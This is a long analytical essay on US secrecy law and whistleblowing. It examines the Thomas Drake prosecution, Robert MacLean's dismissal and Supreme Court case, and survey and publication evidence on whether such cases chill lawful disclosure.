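FBI agents searched Drake's home in 2007. They interviewed him in three sessions between 28 November 2007 and 18 April 2008, for a total of about 19 hours according to his lawyers. The NSA suspended his clearance on the day of the first session, and he resigned in April 2008 to avoid dismissal. On 14 April 2010, the grand jury indicted him on ten counts.

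Counts One to Five were retention charges under section 793(e), one for each of five documents. Count Six alleged that he had obstructed justice by destroying, altering or hiding papers. The last four alleged that he had lied to the FBI by saying that:

- he never gave Reporter A classified information (Count Seven);
- he did not bring classified documents home (Count Eight);
- he copied only unclassified passages out of classified documents (Count Nine);
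- he never took handwritten notes containing classified information (Count Ten).

No count charged Drake with disclosing anything, although the indictment describes his conduct under the heading "The Scheme to Retain and Disclose Classified Information". Bennett made the same distinction at the hearing, calling it "a retention case". Prosecutors nevertheless planned to tell the jury that Drake had taken papers home for the reporter, as evidence that he kept them wilfully. They could then use the contact with Gorman to explain Drake's purpose without having to prove, for the Espionage Act counts, what Gorman had received.

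The allegations about concealment were the strongest part of the prosecution's case. According to the indictment, Drake copied text from NSA documents into an untitled Word file so that the printed pages no longer carried classification markings. He also allegedly shredded papers and deleted files at home between April 2006 and November 2007, knowing the FBI was investigating leaks to the press. The lead prosecutor, William Welch, told Bennett that Drake had marked parts of some documents "secret" and had admitted in interviews that their subject matter was classified. If Welch had proved this, a jury would have had good reason to doubt that Drake misunderstood what he was keeping.

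The alias and the encrypted e-mail are weaker evidence. Drake's agreements required him to submit material to the NSA for review before making it public, so he had a reason to hide his dealings with a reporter even if he meant to share only unclassified information. The obstruction charge was also vague about what he had destroyed. When Deborah Boardman, Wyda's colleague, asked prosecutors to identify the papers, Welch objected that they could not know whether a destroyed document had been classified. Bennett found the indictment detailed enough and did not order prosecutors to say more. Drake denied all ten charges, and no jury heard the evidence.

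### The five documents

The documents differed in how they had reached Drake's house, and only some had a clear connection to the reporter.

| Count | Document | Where agents found it | Status at the NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | "What a Success", a two-page e-mail | Drake's e-mail archive | Secret; declassified in July 2010 |
| Two | "Regular Meetings", a two-page schedule | Drake's e-mail archive | Marked "Unclassified/For Official Use Only"; prosecutors said it was really classified |
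| Three | "Volume is our Friend", four pages in the form of an e-mail | Basement | Classified, according to prosecutors |
| Four | "Trial and Testing", three pages in the form of an e-mail | Basement | Classified, according to prosecutors |
| Five | "Collections Sites", five pages in the form of an e-mail | Basement | Classified, according to prosecutors |

Drake acknowledged bringing home the first two to share with Gorman. According to a press account quoted by emptywheel, a national security blog, both concerned Turbulence, the programme that succeeded Trailblazer.

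Wyda said that all five documents were marked "Unclassified" when agents found them. Welch said that Drake had manipulated the markings on all but "Regular Meetings" to get the papers out of the building. The defence disputed that the documents were classified. The markings were therefore not reliable evidence of how the NSA had originally labelled the papers, and each side needed other evidence to show what Drake had known.

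The defence said the basement papers had nothing to do with the newspaper. Wyda described one as an e-mail to the inspector general's investigators and the other two as rough notes for material that Drake later gave them. According to the defence, Drake had handled so many documents for the inquiry that he took a few home by mistake. Wyda argued that someone deliberately building a private file would have kept something better, such as a final summary of his evidence.

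John Pearson, another prosecutor, objected that Drake had been able to give the investigators classified documents through a secure process at work, so helping them gave him no reason to have any of the papers at home. The defence wanted to compare the basement notes with the paper documents Drake had given the inspector general, to show that the notes were early drafts. But Welch said the inspector general's office had destroyed most of its paper copies. Bennett told the prosecutors to find out what remained.

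### "Regular Meetings"

The document behind Count Two listed meetings about an NSA programme. An NSA employee had posted it on the agency's internal network, marked "Unclassified/For Official Use Only" at the top and bottom of both pages. The version on Drake's computer looked identical. Prosecutors conceded that the NSA had distributed it as unclassified, but said this was a mistake, since the employee who posted it was not a classification expert.

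Welch argued that section 793(e) does not require any marking, so the wrong one could not defeat the charge. An NSA official with the authority to classify information would testify that the schedule was classified, and Welch said Drake knew this despite the label. Welch also argued that the label "For Official Use Only" meant the document was not for the public, so Drake had to send it to the NSA's prepublication reviewers before showing it to a reporter. He said the reviewers were there to catch this kind of labeling mistake.

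Boardman replied that prosecutors were inconsistent, because they treated classification markings as important evidence that Drake had notice on the other four retention counts but dismissed the marking on this one as meaningless. She also pointed out that "For Official Use Only" applies only to unclassified material, so the phrase could hardly have warned Drake that the schedule was secret.

The duty to seek review shows, at most, that Drake broke an NSA rule. Later in the same hearing, Pearson agreed that taking unclassified documents home is not a federal crime, although it might violate NSA regulations. To convict Drake on Count Two, prosecutors needed evidence that he knew the law forbade him to keep the schedule. They said they had such evidence, but the example Welch gave in open court was that Drake knew about the review requirement.

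The grand jury may also have heard incomplete evidence. An FBI witness agreed that a non-expert had prepared "an initial" version and that someone had "initially" posted it as unclassified. Boardman argued that this wording wrongly suggested a later correction, and noted that nobody told the jurors how long the label had stayed in place. A government memorandum dated 22 March 2010, three weeks before the indictment, recorded the unclassified marking. The defence said it first saw the memorandum in February 2011. Prosecutors replied that testimony they had handed over five months earlier contained the same information, and Bennett doubted that they had improperly withheld anything.

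On 4 April 2011 Bennett refused to dismiss the count (Knight Institute, *District Ct. Op., United States v. Drake*, 2011). He had indicated at the hearing that the defence could use the marking at trial to challenge the claim that Drake acted wilfully. The ruling did not mean that Bennett accepted the government's view of what Drake knew.

### "What a Success" and J. William Leonard's objection

The e-mail in Count One was titled "What a Wonderful Success". According to The Washington Post's *Ex-federal official calls U.S. classification system 'dysfunctional'*, it contained praise from General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, for employees who had worked on one of the agency's programmes. Two paragraphs were marked "secret". The NSA declassified the e-mail three months after the indictment. That did not by itself undermine the charge, which concerned what Drake had in November 2007,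 because information that was once sensitive can stop being so. But it was hard to establish what information in the e-mail had been secret.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Defense, Critique of NSA Classification Action Released* describes two explanations the NSA gave. In November 2010 the agency said that the e-mail revealed technical details of its capabilities and "a specific level of effort and commitment". In March 2011 it added that the e-mail discussed the response to a malicious attack on a government computer system, and that this could help an adversary find weaknesses.

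J. William Leonard found neither explanation convincing. He had directed the Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors classification across the government, and he had agreed to testify for Drake. In his reading, the e-mail contained no technical details. It mentioned several programmes by unclassified nicknames without explaining what they did. Leonard accepted that details of a cyberattack could be secret, but said the e-mail had none, and that if it had, the NSA should have kept it classified.

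In the summer of 2011, after the case ended, Bennett allowed Leonard to use the document in a formal complaint to his old office. Leonard was more concerned with the senior officials who reviewed the e-mail and let it support a felony charge than with the employee who first marked it. He wanted the government to punish those officials, and pointed out that the presidential order on classification provides comparable penalties for leaking secrets and for classifying information improperly.

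Leonard also mocked the NSA's judgement in the Los Angeles Times' *When secrecy gets out of hand* (2011). On 8 June 2011, the day before the prosecution of Drake collapsed, the agency announced that it had declassified a study of cryptography from 1809, which had been available on Google Books for years.

In December 2012 John Fitzpatrick, who then ran the oversight office, decided that the NSA's handling of the e-mail did not warrant the sanctions Leonard had sought in his complaint, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Complaint Arising from Thomas Drake Case Dismissed*. That decision does not establish that the classification was sound. Leonard's opinion calls for some caution because he had been a defence witness, but anyone could check his description of the e-mail after the NSA released it in 2012. The change in the agency's explanation also makes his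 criticism more plausible.

Even if Leonard was right, Drake could still have been guilty, because the charge did not depend on classification. But it would have been hard to argue that releasing an e-mail with little information about the programmes it named could damage the country.

### What the jury would have heard

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Overclassification is "Irrelevant," Drake Prosecutors Say*, prosecutors asked Bennett on 25 February 2011 to stop the defence from arguing that Drake had acted as a whistleblower in the public interest, or that the government routinely classified too much. They also asked Bennett to exclude the newspaper articles.

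Bennett ruled that Drake could not argue that whistleblowing justified his conduct, and Drake's lawyers said they had no plans to. That defence would have required a reasonable belief that he had to act to prevent imminent harm, no adequate alternative, and a direct link between his action and avoiding the harm. But Bennett allowed evidence that Drake had cooperated with the inspector general, because it could help the jury decide whether he had kept the papers deliberately or by mistake.

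The two sides were closer on overclassification than the motion suggested. Welch accepted that an expert could tell the jury that a particular document in the case should not have been classified, but he objected to testimony that the system as a whole classified too much, arguing that Drake had to obey the rules whatever their faults. Boardman said her expert would mainly answer the government's classification witness, one of 22 people at the NSA with the authority to classify information in the first place. Bennett put off deciding until he had seen the defence's expert disclosures.

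The defence wanted the articles in evidence to show that they contained nothing from the documents in Drake's basement. Welch objected that an article proves little about what a source handed over, because reporters, editors and lawyers all decide what to print. Bennett thought this affected how much weight the articles deserved rather than whether jurors should see them, and he agreed to admit redacted versions. He also made clear that he did not want either side to call Gorman, because he had no wish to jail a reporter for refusing to testify.

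### The challenge to section 793(e)

Drake's lawyers also argued that the law was too vague to have warned him that keeping these papers was criminal, and so broad that it restricted protected speech. Wyda's main precedent was the case of Samuel Loring Morison, the naval analyst convicted over leaked satellite photographs. In a separate opinion in that case, Judge Wilkinson thought the political reaction would make using the Act against people who exposed waste and misconduct "a rare and unrealistic prospect". Wyda told Bennett that Drake now faced such a prosecution, over a meeting schedule and what Wyda called an "attaboy" e-mail.

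Bennett rejected both arguments on 13 April 2011. He held that the courts had long since settled the meaning of the Act's main terms, and that Drake's secrecy agreements had given him ample warning. Because the case concerned documents, prosecutors needed to prove only wilfulness. Bennett explained that people can recognise a defence document from its "content, markings or design" more easily than they can recognise sensitive information passed on by word of mouth. That reasoning is harder to apply to "Regular Meetings", which was marked unclassified, than to a paper stamped Secret.

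On free speech, Bennett wrote that the Act left Drake free to criticise the NSA and even to contact the press, so long as he did not keep classified defence documents at home. He added that the whistleblower law allowed intelligence employees to complain "without fear of reprisals". That was too optimistic, because the section of the U.S. Code he cited excludes the NSA.

The same opinion upheld the Classified Information Procedures Act, which requires defendants to disclose before trial what classified information they expect to use. Drake's lawyers said this forced him to reveal his testimony and his questions for prosecution witnesses in advance. Bennett relied partly on a 2000 ruling against Wen Ho Lee, which held that the right to question witnesses does not include a right to surprise them.

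### How the case collapsed

Prosecutors had won most of the main legal arguments, but they still had to present their evidence in a public courtroom. Welch proposed that jurors read the classified documents while the public saw edited substitutes and witnesses referred to the documents only in general terms or by code. Boardman argued that this would effectively close the trial and make it impossible to question the government's experts properly.

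The decisive rulings came in June. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Bennett held on 2 June that a 1959 law protecting the NSA's activities allowed the government to remove even unclassified information from exhibits, and that this would not unfairly harm Drake. But he had also decided that evidence about one of the agency's signals intelligence programmes could be made public. The Federation of American Scientists' *USA v. Thomas A. Drake*, a chronology of the court filings, shows that prosecutors promised on 5 June to delete every reference to a certain technology. Two days later, Bennett issued a sealed order about the proposed substitutes. Drake signed a plea agreement on 9 June, a few days before the trial was due to start.

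Prosecutors cited the ruling on public evidence as part of their reason for moving to dismiss the indictment (Knight Institute, *Gov't Mot. to Dismiss Indictment at time of Sentencing*, 2011). Emptywheel (2011) inferred that they had already withdrawn the three basement documents because they could not provide adequate substitutes, though the blog acknowledged that the exhibit numbers might not match the order of the counts. If the inference is right, the retention case would have depended on the schedule and the congratulatory e-mail, the hardest documents to present as dangerous.

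Bennett had ruled in April that prosecutors did not have to prove Drake believed the information would harm the United States, which left them with the problem of proving wilfulness. The Nation's *Government Case Against Whistleblower Thomas Drake Collapses* nevertheless cites the difficulty of proving that belief as a further reason the case failed. As in Lee's case, the prosecution ended when the government faced the prospect of exposing secrets at trial, and no jury decided whether the papers were national defense information.

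### The plea, the sentence and the cost

Drake pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a government computer. The government dropped all ten counts in the original indictment, which had not included this charge. *Defendant's Sentencing Memorandum* (Wyda and Boardman, 2011) described the case as his first brush with the law.

On 15 July 2011 Bennett sentenced him to a year's probation and 240 hours of community service. Welch had also asked for a $50,000 fine to "send a message" to other government employees, according to Secrecy News' *Handling of Drake Leak Case Was "Unconscionable," Court Said* (2011). He wanted Drake to pay at least $10,000, the value of a whistleblowing prize Drake had received that April. Bennett refused to impose any fine, saying the case had already cost Drake far more.

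Bennett's criticism focused on the delay. Drake had waited about two and a half years after the search to learn whether prosecutors would charge him, and then more than a year for a trial that they abandoned at the last moment. Bennett called this "four years of hell" and "unconscionable". Welch told Bennett he could not explain the timing. Bennett did not rule that the Espionage Act charges were baseless, and he had allowed them to go to trial.

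*Judge Has Choice Words for Justice Department's Prosecution of Drake*, published by the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group that had filed a brief on Drake's behalf, gives Bennett's account of Drake's losses. Drake had spent $82,000 on lawyers before he ran out of money and had to rely on public defenders. He had lost his job five years short of qualifying for a federal pension, and Bennett expected that he would never work for the government again. By then Drake was working for an hourly wage at an Apple Store.

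Drake also complained that the NSA had retaliated against him for whistleblowing. The Defense Department's inspector general, whose office Drake had helped with its Trailblazer inquiry, rejected the claim in 2015. His office had examined only five months of the ten years the complaint covered, according to the press release *Sharp Criticism Follows Rejection of NSA Whistleblower's Retaliation Claim* (Common Dreams, 2015).

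## Robert MacLean: a message marked sensitive three years later

Prosecutors maintained that all five of Drake's documents were classified, whatever their markings. Robert MacLean lost his job over a text message that the government never claimed was classified. MacLean was a federal air marshal, an armed officer who travels undercover on passenger flights to stop hijackings. In 2003 he told a reporter that his agency was about to take marshals off long-distance flights. The agency fired him, but no prosecutor charged him. He challenged the dismissal up to the Supreme Court, which had to decide whether an agency's own secrecy rules can override the law that protects whistleblowers.

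### The cancelled missions

On 26 July 2003 the Department of Homeland Security warned in a confidential advisory that al-Qaeda was planning suicide hijackings and that at least one might happen before the end of the summer. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of the department that employs air marshals, called all the marshals in for briefings. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, published by FindLaw, an official told MacLean's group that the hijackers planned to smuggle weapons through foreign airports in camera equipment or children's toys.

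A few days later MacLean, who was based in Las Vegas, received a text message cancelling all overnight missions from the city until early August. He thought this was dangerous. He also thought it was illegal, because federal law required a marshal on every flight that presented high security risks and gave priority to long nonstop flights like those hijacked in September 2001. A supervisor told him the TSA wanted "to save money on hotel costs". MacLean then called the department's inspector general, where an agent said there was "nothing that could be done".

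On 29 July he told a reporter at MSNBC, which ran a story headlined "Air Marshals pulled from key flights". Several members of Congress protested, and within 24 hours the TSA put the marshals back.

The agency later gave a different account, saying that the message did not reflect a final decision by the air marshals' director and that no cancellation took place, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *MacLean v. Homeland* (2008). If so, the disclosure may have been unnecessary, but MacLean could hardly have known that, since by his account the message told marshals to cancel their hotel reservations and call the office for new schedules.

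### A label for unclassified information

The TSA dismissed MacLean for disclosing Sensitive Security Information (SSI). SSI is unclassified information about transport security, and a regulation restricts its release. The category grew out of a 1974 law on air security. Congress gave the TSA responsibility for it after the September 2001 attacks and broadened the agency's mandate in 2002. The rules in force in 2003 listed 18 kinds of SSI, including information on "specific numbers of Federal Air Marshals, deployments or missions".

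According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for Petitioner*, a significant amount of this material would qualify for formal classification. The TSA leaves it unclassified to allow quick sharing with airport and airline employees, many of whom have no security clearance. Staff may pass SSI only to people with a "need to know". The regulations made an unauthorised disclosure grounds for a civil penalty or other "enforcement or corrective action", which in MacLean's case meant dismissal.

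### Dismissed in April, designated in August

The TSA did not know who had spoken to MSNBC until it investigated MacLean for a second media appearance. In September 2004 he appeared in disguise on *NBC Nightly News* to criticise the marshals' dress code, which he thought made them easy to spot, and colleagues recognised his voice. When investigators questioned him the following May, he also admitted speaking to MSNBC and wrote that he had "NO REGRETS".

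The agency proposed three charges against him in September 2005. Frank Donzanti, the official who decided the case, found that the evidence did not support the two concerning unauthorised contact with the media. He upheld only the charge of disclosing SSI, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Robert J. MacLean v. Department of Homeland Security* (2009), and the dismissal took effect on 11 April 2006.

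The message had carried no SSI marking. The Project On Government Oversight's *Robert MacLean v. Department of Homeland Security (DHS)* notes that the TSA did not dispute this. In testimony excerpted in the Government Accountability Project's *MacLean v. Dept. of Homeland Security* (2018), a witness said he believed the letters "SSI" had to appear at the top and bottom of a document.

MacLean appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to their dismissal. On 31 August 2006, while that appeal was pending, the TSA issued a two-page order declaring that the message had been SSI when he disclosed it. The agency gave him no chance to present evidence first, and he argued that the order was retroactive.

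The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It held that information about air marshal deployments was automatically SSI under the 2003 rules, so the TSA had only applied an existing rule to an old message. The Energy Department had reasoned similarly about Wen Ho Lee's unreviewed files, though no court settled their status.

The order gave the TSA an advantage, even if it changed no rule. At the Board, the agency had to prove that the message was more likely than not SSI. The appeals court asked only whether "substantial evidence" supported the order, and it deferred to the TSA's reading of its own regulation. A Board administrative judge thought the order should make no difference, because it did not exist when the TSA brought the charge. The Board overruled him in 2009 and treated the appeals court's finding as binding.

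MacLean would probably have lost on this point even without the late order, since a message cancelling missions fits easily within a rule about "deployments or missions". The order matters more because it shows that, when information can be restricted without a marking, employees have to work out for themselves whether a rule covers it, and the agency can wait until after dismissing them to give its answer. MacLean told the Center for Public Integrity, in *A Shrill Message for Whistleblowers*, that government employees would not know what they could safely disclose.

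### What MacLean knew

The Ninth Circuit had left MacLean free to argue that he honestly believed the message was not SSI. He made that argument to Franklin Kang, another judge at the Merit Systems Protection Board, who decided *Robert J. MacLean v. Department of Homeland Security* (2010). Marshals carried an encrypted, password-protected handheld computer and an ordinary Nokia phone. The message had come to the Nokia. MacLean called it "just a plain message" and said he assumed the agency would have sent anything sensitive to the handheld computer.

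Kang did not believe him. MacLean had signed a statement that he had attended SSI training and read the policy. He knew the agency had dismissed marshals for telling their partners which flight to meet, and he agreed that telling someone a particular flight had no marshal would endanger it. He had also testified earlier that it did not matter to him whether the information was SSI. Kang therefore treated MacLean's training as sufficient warning, much as the judge in Drake's case relied on Drake's secrecy agreements. An employee who had less training, or who disclosed information less like the examples in the course, would have a better argument.

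The evidence of harm was weaker. Asked whether the disclosure had done any actual damage, Donzanti said, "There could have been." He said it had told potential attackers which flights were unprotected and had forced schedulers to rearrange their work. Kang accepted that the disclosure had improved protection on the Las Vegas flights, but reasoned that the agency had to move resources to provide it because it had a limited number of marshals. Donzanti added that MacLean did not have all the information behind such decisions. This lack of information is a serious objection to letting individual marshals decide what to reveal, although the only reason MacLean's supervisor had given him for the cancellations was the cost of hotels.

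Kang upheld the dismissal even though Donzanti described MacLean's work, apart from the disclosure, as exemplary. The full Board agreed in 2011.

### Why a regulation was not "law"

The Whistleblower Protection Act forbids federal agencies to punish employees for disclosing what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It has two exceptions. The first covers information, including classified information, that an executive order requires to be kept secret for national defence or foreign affairs. The second covers disclosures "specifically prohibited by law". Since SSI was not classified, the government had to rely on the second.

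The Board had accepted that the SSI regulation counted as "law" because Congress had told the TSA to write it. In 2013 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the Board's decisions, disagreed. It considered dismissal a reasonable penalty if the Act did not protect MacLean, but sent the case back for the Board to decide whether the Act did. The government appealed to the Supreme Court and lost seven votes to two on 21 January 2015. According to *Air Marshal Whistleblower Wins 7-2 Supreme Court Victory* (2015), by the Government Accountability Project, whose legal director represented MacLean, this was the Court's first case testing the Act.

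Chief Justice Roberts began with the wording of the statute. Congress had used the phrase "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in the same section, including once in the sentence that contained the exception. That sentence protected employees who reported a violation of any "law, rule, or regulation", but its exception covered only disclosures prohibited by "law". Roberts concluded that Congress had left out rules and regulations deliberately.

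He found support in the exception for executive orders, which applies only to action by the president. He reasoned that it would be odd for the neighbouring exception to let any agency restrict whistleblowing through its own rules. An agency could then escape the Act by issuing a regulation that prohibited all whistleblowing, even though Congress had passed the Act because it did not trust agencies to regulate their own whistleblowers. This concern had some basis at the TSA, which the department's inspector general later accused of misusing the SSI label to hide security lapses from the public, according to The American Conservative.

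The government argued more narrowly that the only regulations that counted as "law" were those Congress had expressly ordered an agency to make. Roberts noted that the government could not point to a single dictionary, statute or court decision outside this case that used the word this way. The government's lawyer had also told the Federal Circuit that the phrase "here means statute".

That left the argument that the statute behind the SSI rules was itself a prohibition. It provides that the TSA "shall prescribe regulations" against disclosing information if the agency's head decides that disclosure would harm transport security. Roberts held that these words authorized the agency to prohibit disclosures but did not themselves prohibit any. The government maintained that the statute required the TSA to prohibit MacLean's disclosure, yet the government would have allowed an employee to say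 that marshals would be missing from important flights without naming the flights. Roberts pointed out that nothing in the statute draws that line, so it must have come from the agency's discretion.

### The dissent and the warning about safety

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Kennedy, agreed that a regulation is not "law" in this sense but disagreed about the statute. The word "shall" required the TSA to prohibit harmful disclosures, she wrote, and let it decide only which information was harmful. Congress cannot list every document it wants kept secret, so it has to leave some of that work to agencies. Her best evidence was a 1978 Senate report, which named a law making the director of central intelligence "responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods" as one that would trigger the exception. That law also left the director to decide what needed protection.

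Sotomayor thought the result would have been different if Congress had written that disclosing harmful information "is prohibited" and then told the TSA to make rules. She called the majority's approach "sheer formalism". The criticism is fair, but the formality helps employees, who can check a statute for a prohibition more easily than they can predict what an agency will later decide was harmful.

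The government had warned that protecting disclosures like MacLean's would "gravely endanger public safety" by leaving secrecy to the judgement of 60,000 TSA employees. It stressed that they could still report concerns confidentially to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers. MacLean had tried the inspector general first, but the cancellations stood until the story appeared. Roberts called the safety concerns legitimate but left them to Congress, which could rewrite the statute, and the president, who could protect SSI by executive order.

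### Reinstatement and a second dismissal

The Court's ruling returned the case to the Board, which still had to decide whether MacLean had reasonably believed that the cancellations were dangerous or illegal. Government Executive's *TSA Air Marshal Whistleblower Fired for Second Time* (2019) wrongly reported that the Court had ordered the TSA to take him back. The department reinstated him in May 2015, nine years after firing him, and in November Kang found that he was a whistleblower.

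MacLean had asked for a transfer, preferably back to the Border Patrol, but the TSA refused. He spent years in what he regarded as make-work jobs. In March 2019 the agency fired him again, this time citing crude comments about colleagues on a private forum for air marshals called "Flying Pigs". It also accused him of looking at a pornographic website while driving on duty, which he denied, and of lying about how he had copied a visitors' log to identify witnesses against him.

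MacLean's lawyer, Tom Devine, said the agency had been trying to fire him "from the day he was reinstated". The TSA denied retaliation. The timing put MacLean at a disadvantage because the Board had too few members to act on his case. But the stated grounds were unrelated to the 2003 disclosure, so the Supreme Court's ruling could not protect him unless he showed they were a pretext.

### Who can rely on the ruling

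MacLean won because a statute gave him a right to disclose dangers, and his agency could not cancel that right with its own secrecy rule. The Court did not rely on the message's lack of a marking. But a Secret stamp could have changed the outcome, because the exception for executive orders removes protection from anyone who gives properly classified information to a reporter.

This part of the Act does not even protect all federal employees. Congress has exempted the FBI, the CIA and several other intelligence agencies, including Drake's NSA.

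The Act does not cover employees of private companies. An AI company's confidentiality policy has less legal force than a federal regulation, so on the Court's reasoning it should be even less able to override a right that Congress has granted. But an employee who discloses a safety finding would first need a statute that grants such a right and covers private employers.

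## Did the prosecutions silence other people?

Nobody appears to have measured whether the Lee, Drake or MacLean cases had a chilling effect, in which colleagues who were never accused read about a case and then kept quiet about something they could lawfully have reported. The evidence comes from similar groups, such as scientists who avoided the weapons laboratories, federal employees who saw waste, and workers with secrecy clauses in their contracts. It shows fairly clearly that fear of a penalty can change lawful behaviour, but it is much weaker on whether these prosecutions did so.

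### How the threat of a penalty works

An employee deciding whether to report a problem weighs the good the report might do against the harm it might bring on them, which depends partly on the size of the possible penalty. Drake writes in *Through the Looking Glass of Trump Espionage Act Indictment* that he faced "upwards of 35 years in prison", though he was eventually sentenced to a year's probation. Colleagues who followed the case before it collapsed knew only about the possible prison term.

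Whether employees stay silent also depends on how likely they think the penalty is, even if they are wrong. Drake calls the Act a "strict liability law", apparently meaning that a good motive is no defence. Taken literally, this is wrong, since the judge in his case held that prosecutors had to prove wilfulness. Drake described the law as harsher than it is despite having been prosecuted under it, so someone who only read the news reports could easily do the same.

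Uncertainty about what the rule covers makes that estimate harder. Lee's files carried a label meaning that nobody had checked them, Drake's meeting schedule was marked "Unclassified", and the TSA declared MacLean's text message sensitive three years after he disclosed it. People who cannot tell what is prohibited will also avoid some lawful speech.

Prosecution can also harm people even without a conviction. While Drake's case was pending, the authorities took his passport and he needed permission to leave the local area. The judge refused the government's request that he wear an ankle bracelet. In January 2021 the government arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. The government dropped all the charges a year after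 his arrest.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the law allows the naval engineer from the earlier example to tell an inspector about the radar that fails in heavy rain. The figures here are invented. She would pay $20,000 to have the fault fixed, and she thinks a report has a 50 percent chance of getting it fixed, so reporting is worth $10,000 to her. If prosecutors charged her, legal fees and lost pay would cost her $300,000, even if a jury acquitted her.

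| Situation | Her estimate of the chance of a charge | Expected cost | Expected benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule plainly allows the report | 0% | $0 | $10,000 | She reports |
| The rule allows the report, but she cannot be sure of that | 5% | $15,000 | $10,000 | She stays silent |
| The rule is just as unclear, but she can send an unsigned note | 0.5% | $1,500 | $6,000 | She sends the note |

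The first two rows differ only in how likely she thinks a charge is. In both, her report is lawful and the penalty is the same. She stays silent if she puts the chance of a charge above about 3.3 percent ($10,000 divided by $300,000), even if she doesn't expect to be convicted. A clear ruling or written assurance that lowered her estimate from 5 percent to 3 percent would therefore lead her to report, even if Congress left every penalty unchanged.

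In the last row, she still gives her warning, but out of fear she sends it as an unsigned note, which she thinks makes a charge ten times less likely. The note is less useful because the inspector cannot ask her questions, so she puts the chance of a repair at 30 percent instead of 50.

Few people make calculations like this, and some will report a danger regardless of the consequences for themselves. The example is more useful for explaining why a group of employees might report less often than for predicting what any one of them will do.

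### Counting what people did not say

Legal scholars have doubted for decades that anyone could prove such effects. Frederick Schauer, who set out an early version of the theory in 1978, admitted that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable" (quoted in Penney, *Chilling Effects*, 2016). Daniel Solove, another legal scholar, noted that the main evidence is often a person's own statement that fear stopped them, which anyone can make. Courts have been sceptical too. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to army surveillance because a "subjective" chill was no substitute for a specific harm.

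Researchers have tried to get around this problem in two ways. Some ask people about their fears, but people may exaggerate them. Others compare what people did before and after an event, but other changes at the time could explain the difference.

### The weapons laboratories after Lee's dismissal

Asian American staff at the laboratories were worried well before Lee's indictment. In May 1999, two months after Los Alamos dismissed him, some of them told the *Los Angeles Times* about snide remarks and ambiguous warnings ("Spy Scare Taints Labs' Atmosphere, Asian Americans Say"). Raymond Ng, a mechanical engineer at Sandia, spoke of "a lot of fear and concern".

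In early 2000 the Association for Asian American Studies and a second group, Asian Pacific Americans in Higher Education, urged Asian American scientists not to work at the laboratories. According to Democracy Now!, they objected to what they saw as racial discrimination in Lee's treatment.

Some evidence suggests that scientists stayed away, but it includes very few numbers. Salon's *Secret costs* (2000) cited a *New York Times* report that fewer Asian and Asian American scientists were applying to Los Alamos and accepting jobs there. In CBS News' *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs*, Richard Mah, an associate director at Los Alamos, said a boycott had greatly affected the lab's ability to hire Asian Americans, but the article gives no figure. None of these accounts gives the number of people who left.

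The most specific claim comes from a book by the writer Iris Chang, quoted on a Seton Hall University blog. Chang wrote that no Chinese graduate student applied for Los Alamos's top postdoctoral fellowships in February 2000. She estimated that about five of the ten finalists were of Chinese descent in a normal year, so the claim is based on a few people in a single year. The organised boycott probably doesn't explain the lack of applicants, because L. Ling-chi Wang, the professor who led it, launched it in March 2000, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002). News of Lee's arrest could explain it, as could the informal warnings that Chang says were circulating among scientists.

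Supporters of the boycott complained about discrimination, not about document rules. Aaron Lai, a climate researcher at Los Alamos, described "very strong bias, very strong discrimination" in a news report republished by the Federation of American Scientists (2001), although he said the clearance process for Asian scientists had recently improved. Pay was also a grievance. Wang said a study by Congress's auditors supported his complaints, but a Los Alamos spokesman objected that the auditors had compared salaries without accounting for education and years of service.

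None of these people mentioned the markings on Lee's files. If unclear markings had been the main fear, weapons scientists of every background would have had a reason to stay away. Nobody seems to have counted those who did, but nothing in these accounts suggests that scientists of every background stayed away.

### Scientists of Chinese descent after 2018

Researchers have studied a later episode much more closely. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, with the stated aim of stopping Chinese economic espionage. Xie and colleagues write that in practice it mostly targeted academic scientists of Chinese origin, most prominently for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions when they applied for federal grants. The government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and criminally charged about two dozen. It dropped the programme's name in early 2022.

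Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at US universities. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which scientists founded in response to Gang Chen's case, sent the questionnaire through its members and 11 professional associations.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher in the US | 72% |
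| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Had thought about leaving the US | 61% |
| Had considered avoiding federal grants (past and present grant holders only) | 45% |
| Feared conducting research in the US | 42% |
| Felt unwelcome as a researcher in the US | 35% |

Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The 72 percent combines 51 percent who felt unsafe with 21 percent who were unsure. The 45 percent had considered avoiding grants but had not necessarily decided to, and the share falls to 34 percent when the sample includes people who had never held a grant.

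The sample was not random, and nobody knows how many people received the questionnaire and ignored it. Scientists who already felt affected were probably more likely to reply, and respondents knew what the survey was for. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that both biases would exaggerate the harm, but point out that two other surveys found much the same. In one, by the University of Michigan, 59 percent did not feel safe and 28 percent had considered avoiding federal grants. Those samples were not random either, so all three surveys could exaggerate the harm.

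Publication records provide a check on how many people left. Xie and colleagues counted scientists with Chinese surnames who stopped listing a US institution on their papers and listed a Chinese one instead. Across all fields, the yearly number rose from 715 in 2015 to 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. They write that the trend "picked up speed" after the Initiative began. The yearly number did rise by more in the second three years (428) than in the first three (347), but percentage growth slowed from 49% to 40%. China was also offering returning scientists money and prestige throughout this period, so much of the increase might have happened anyway.

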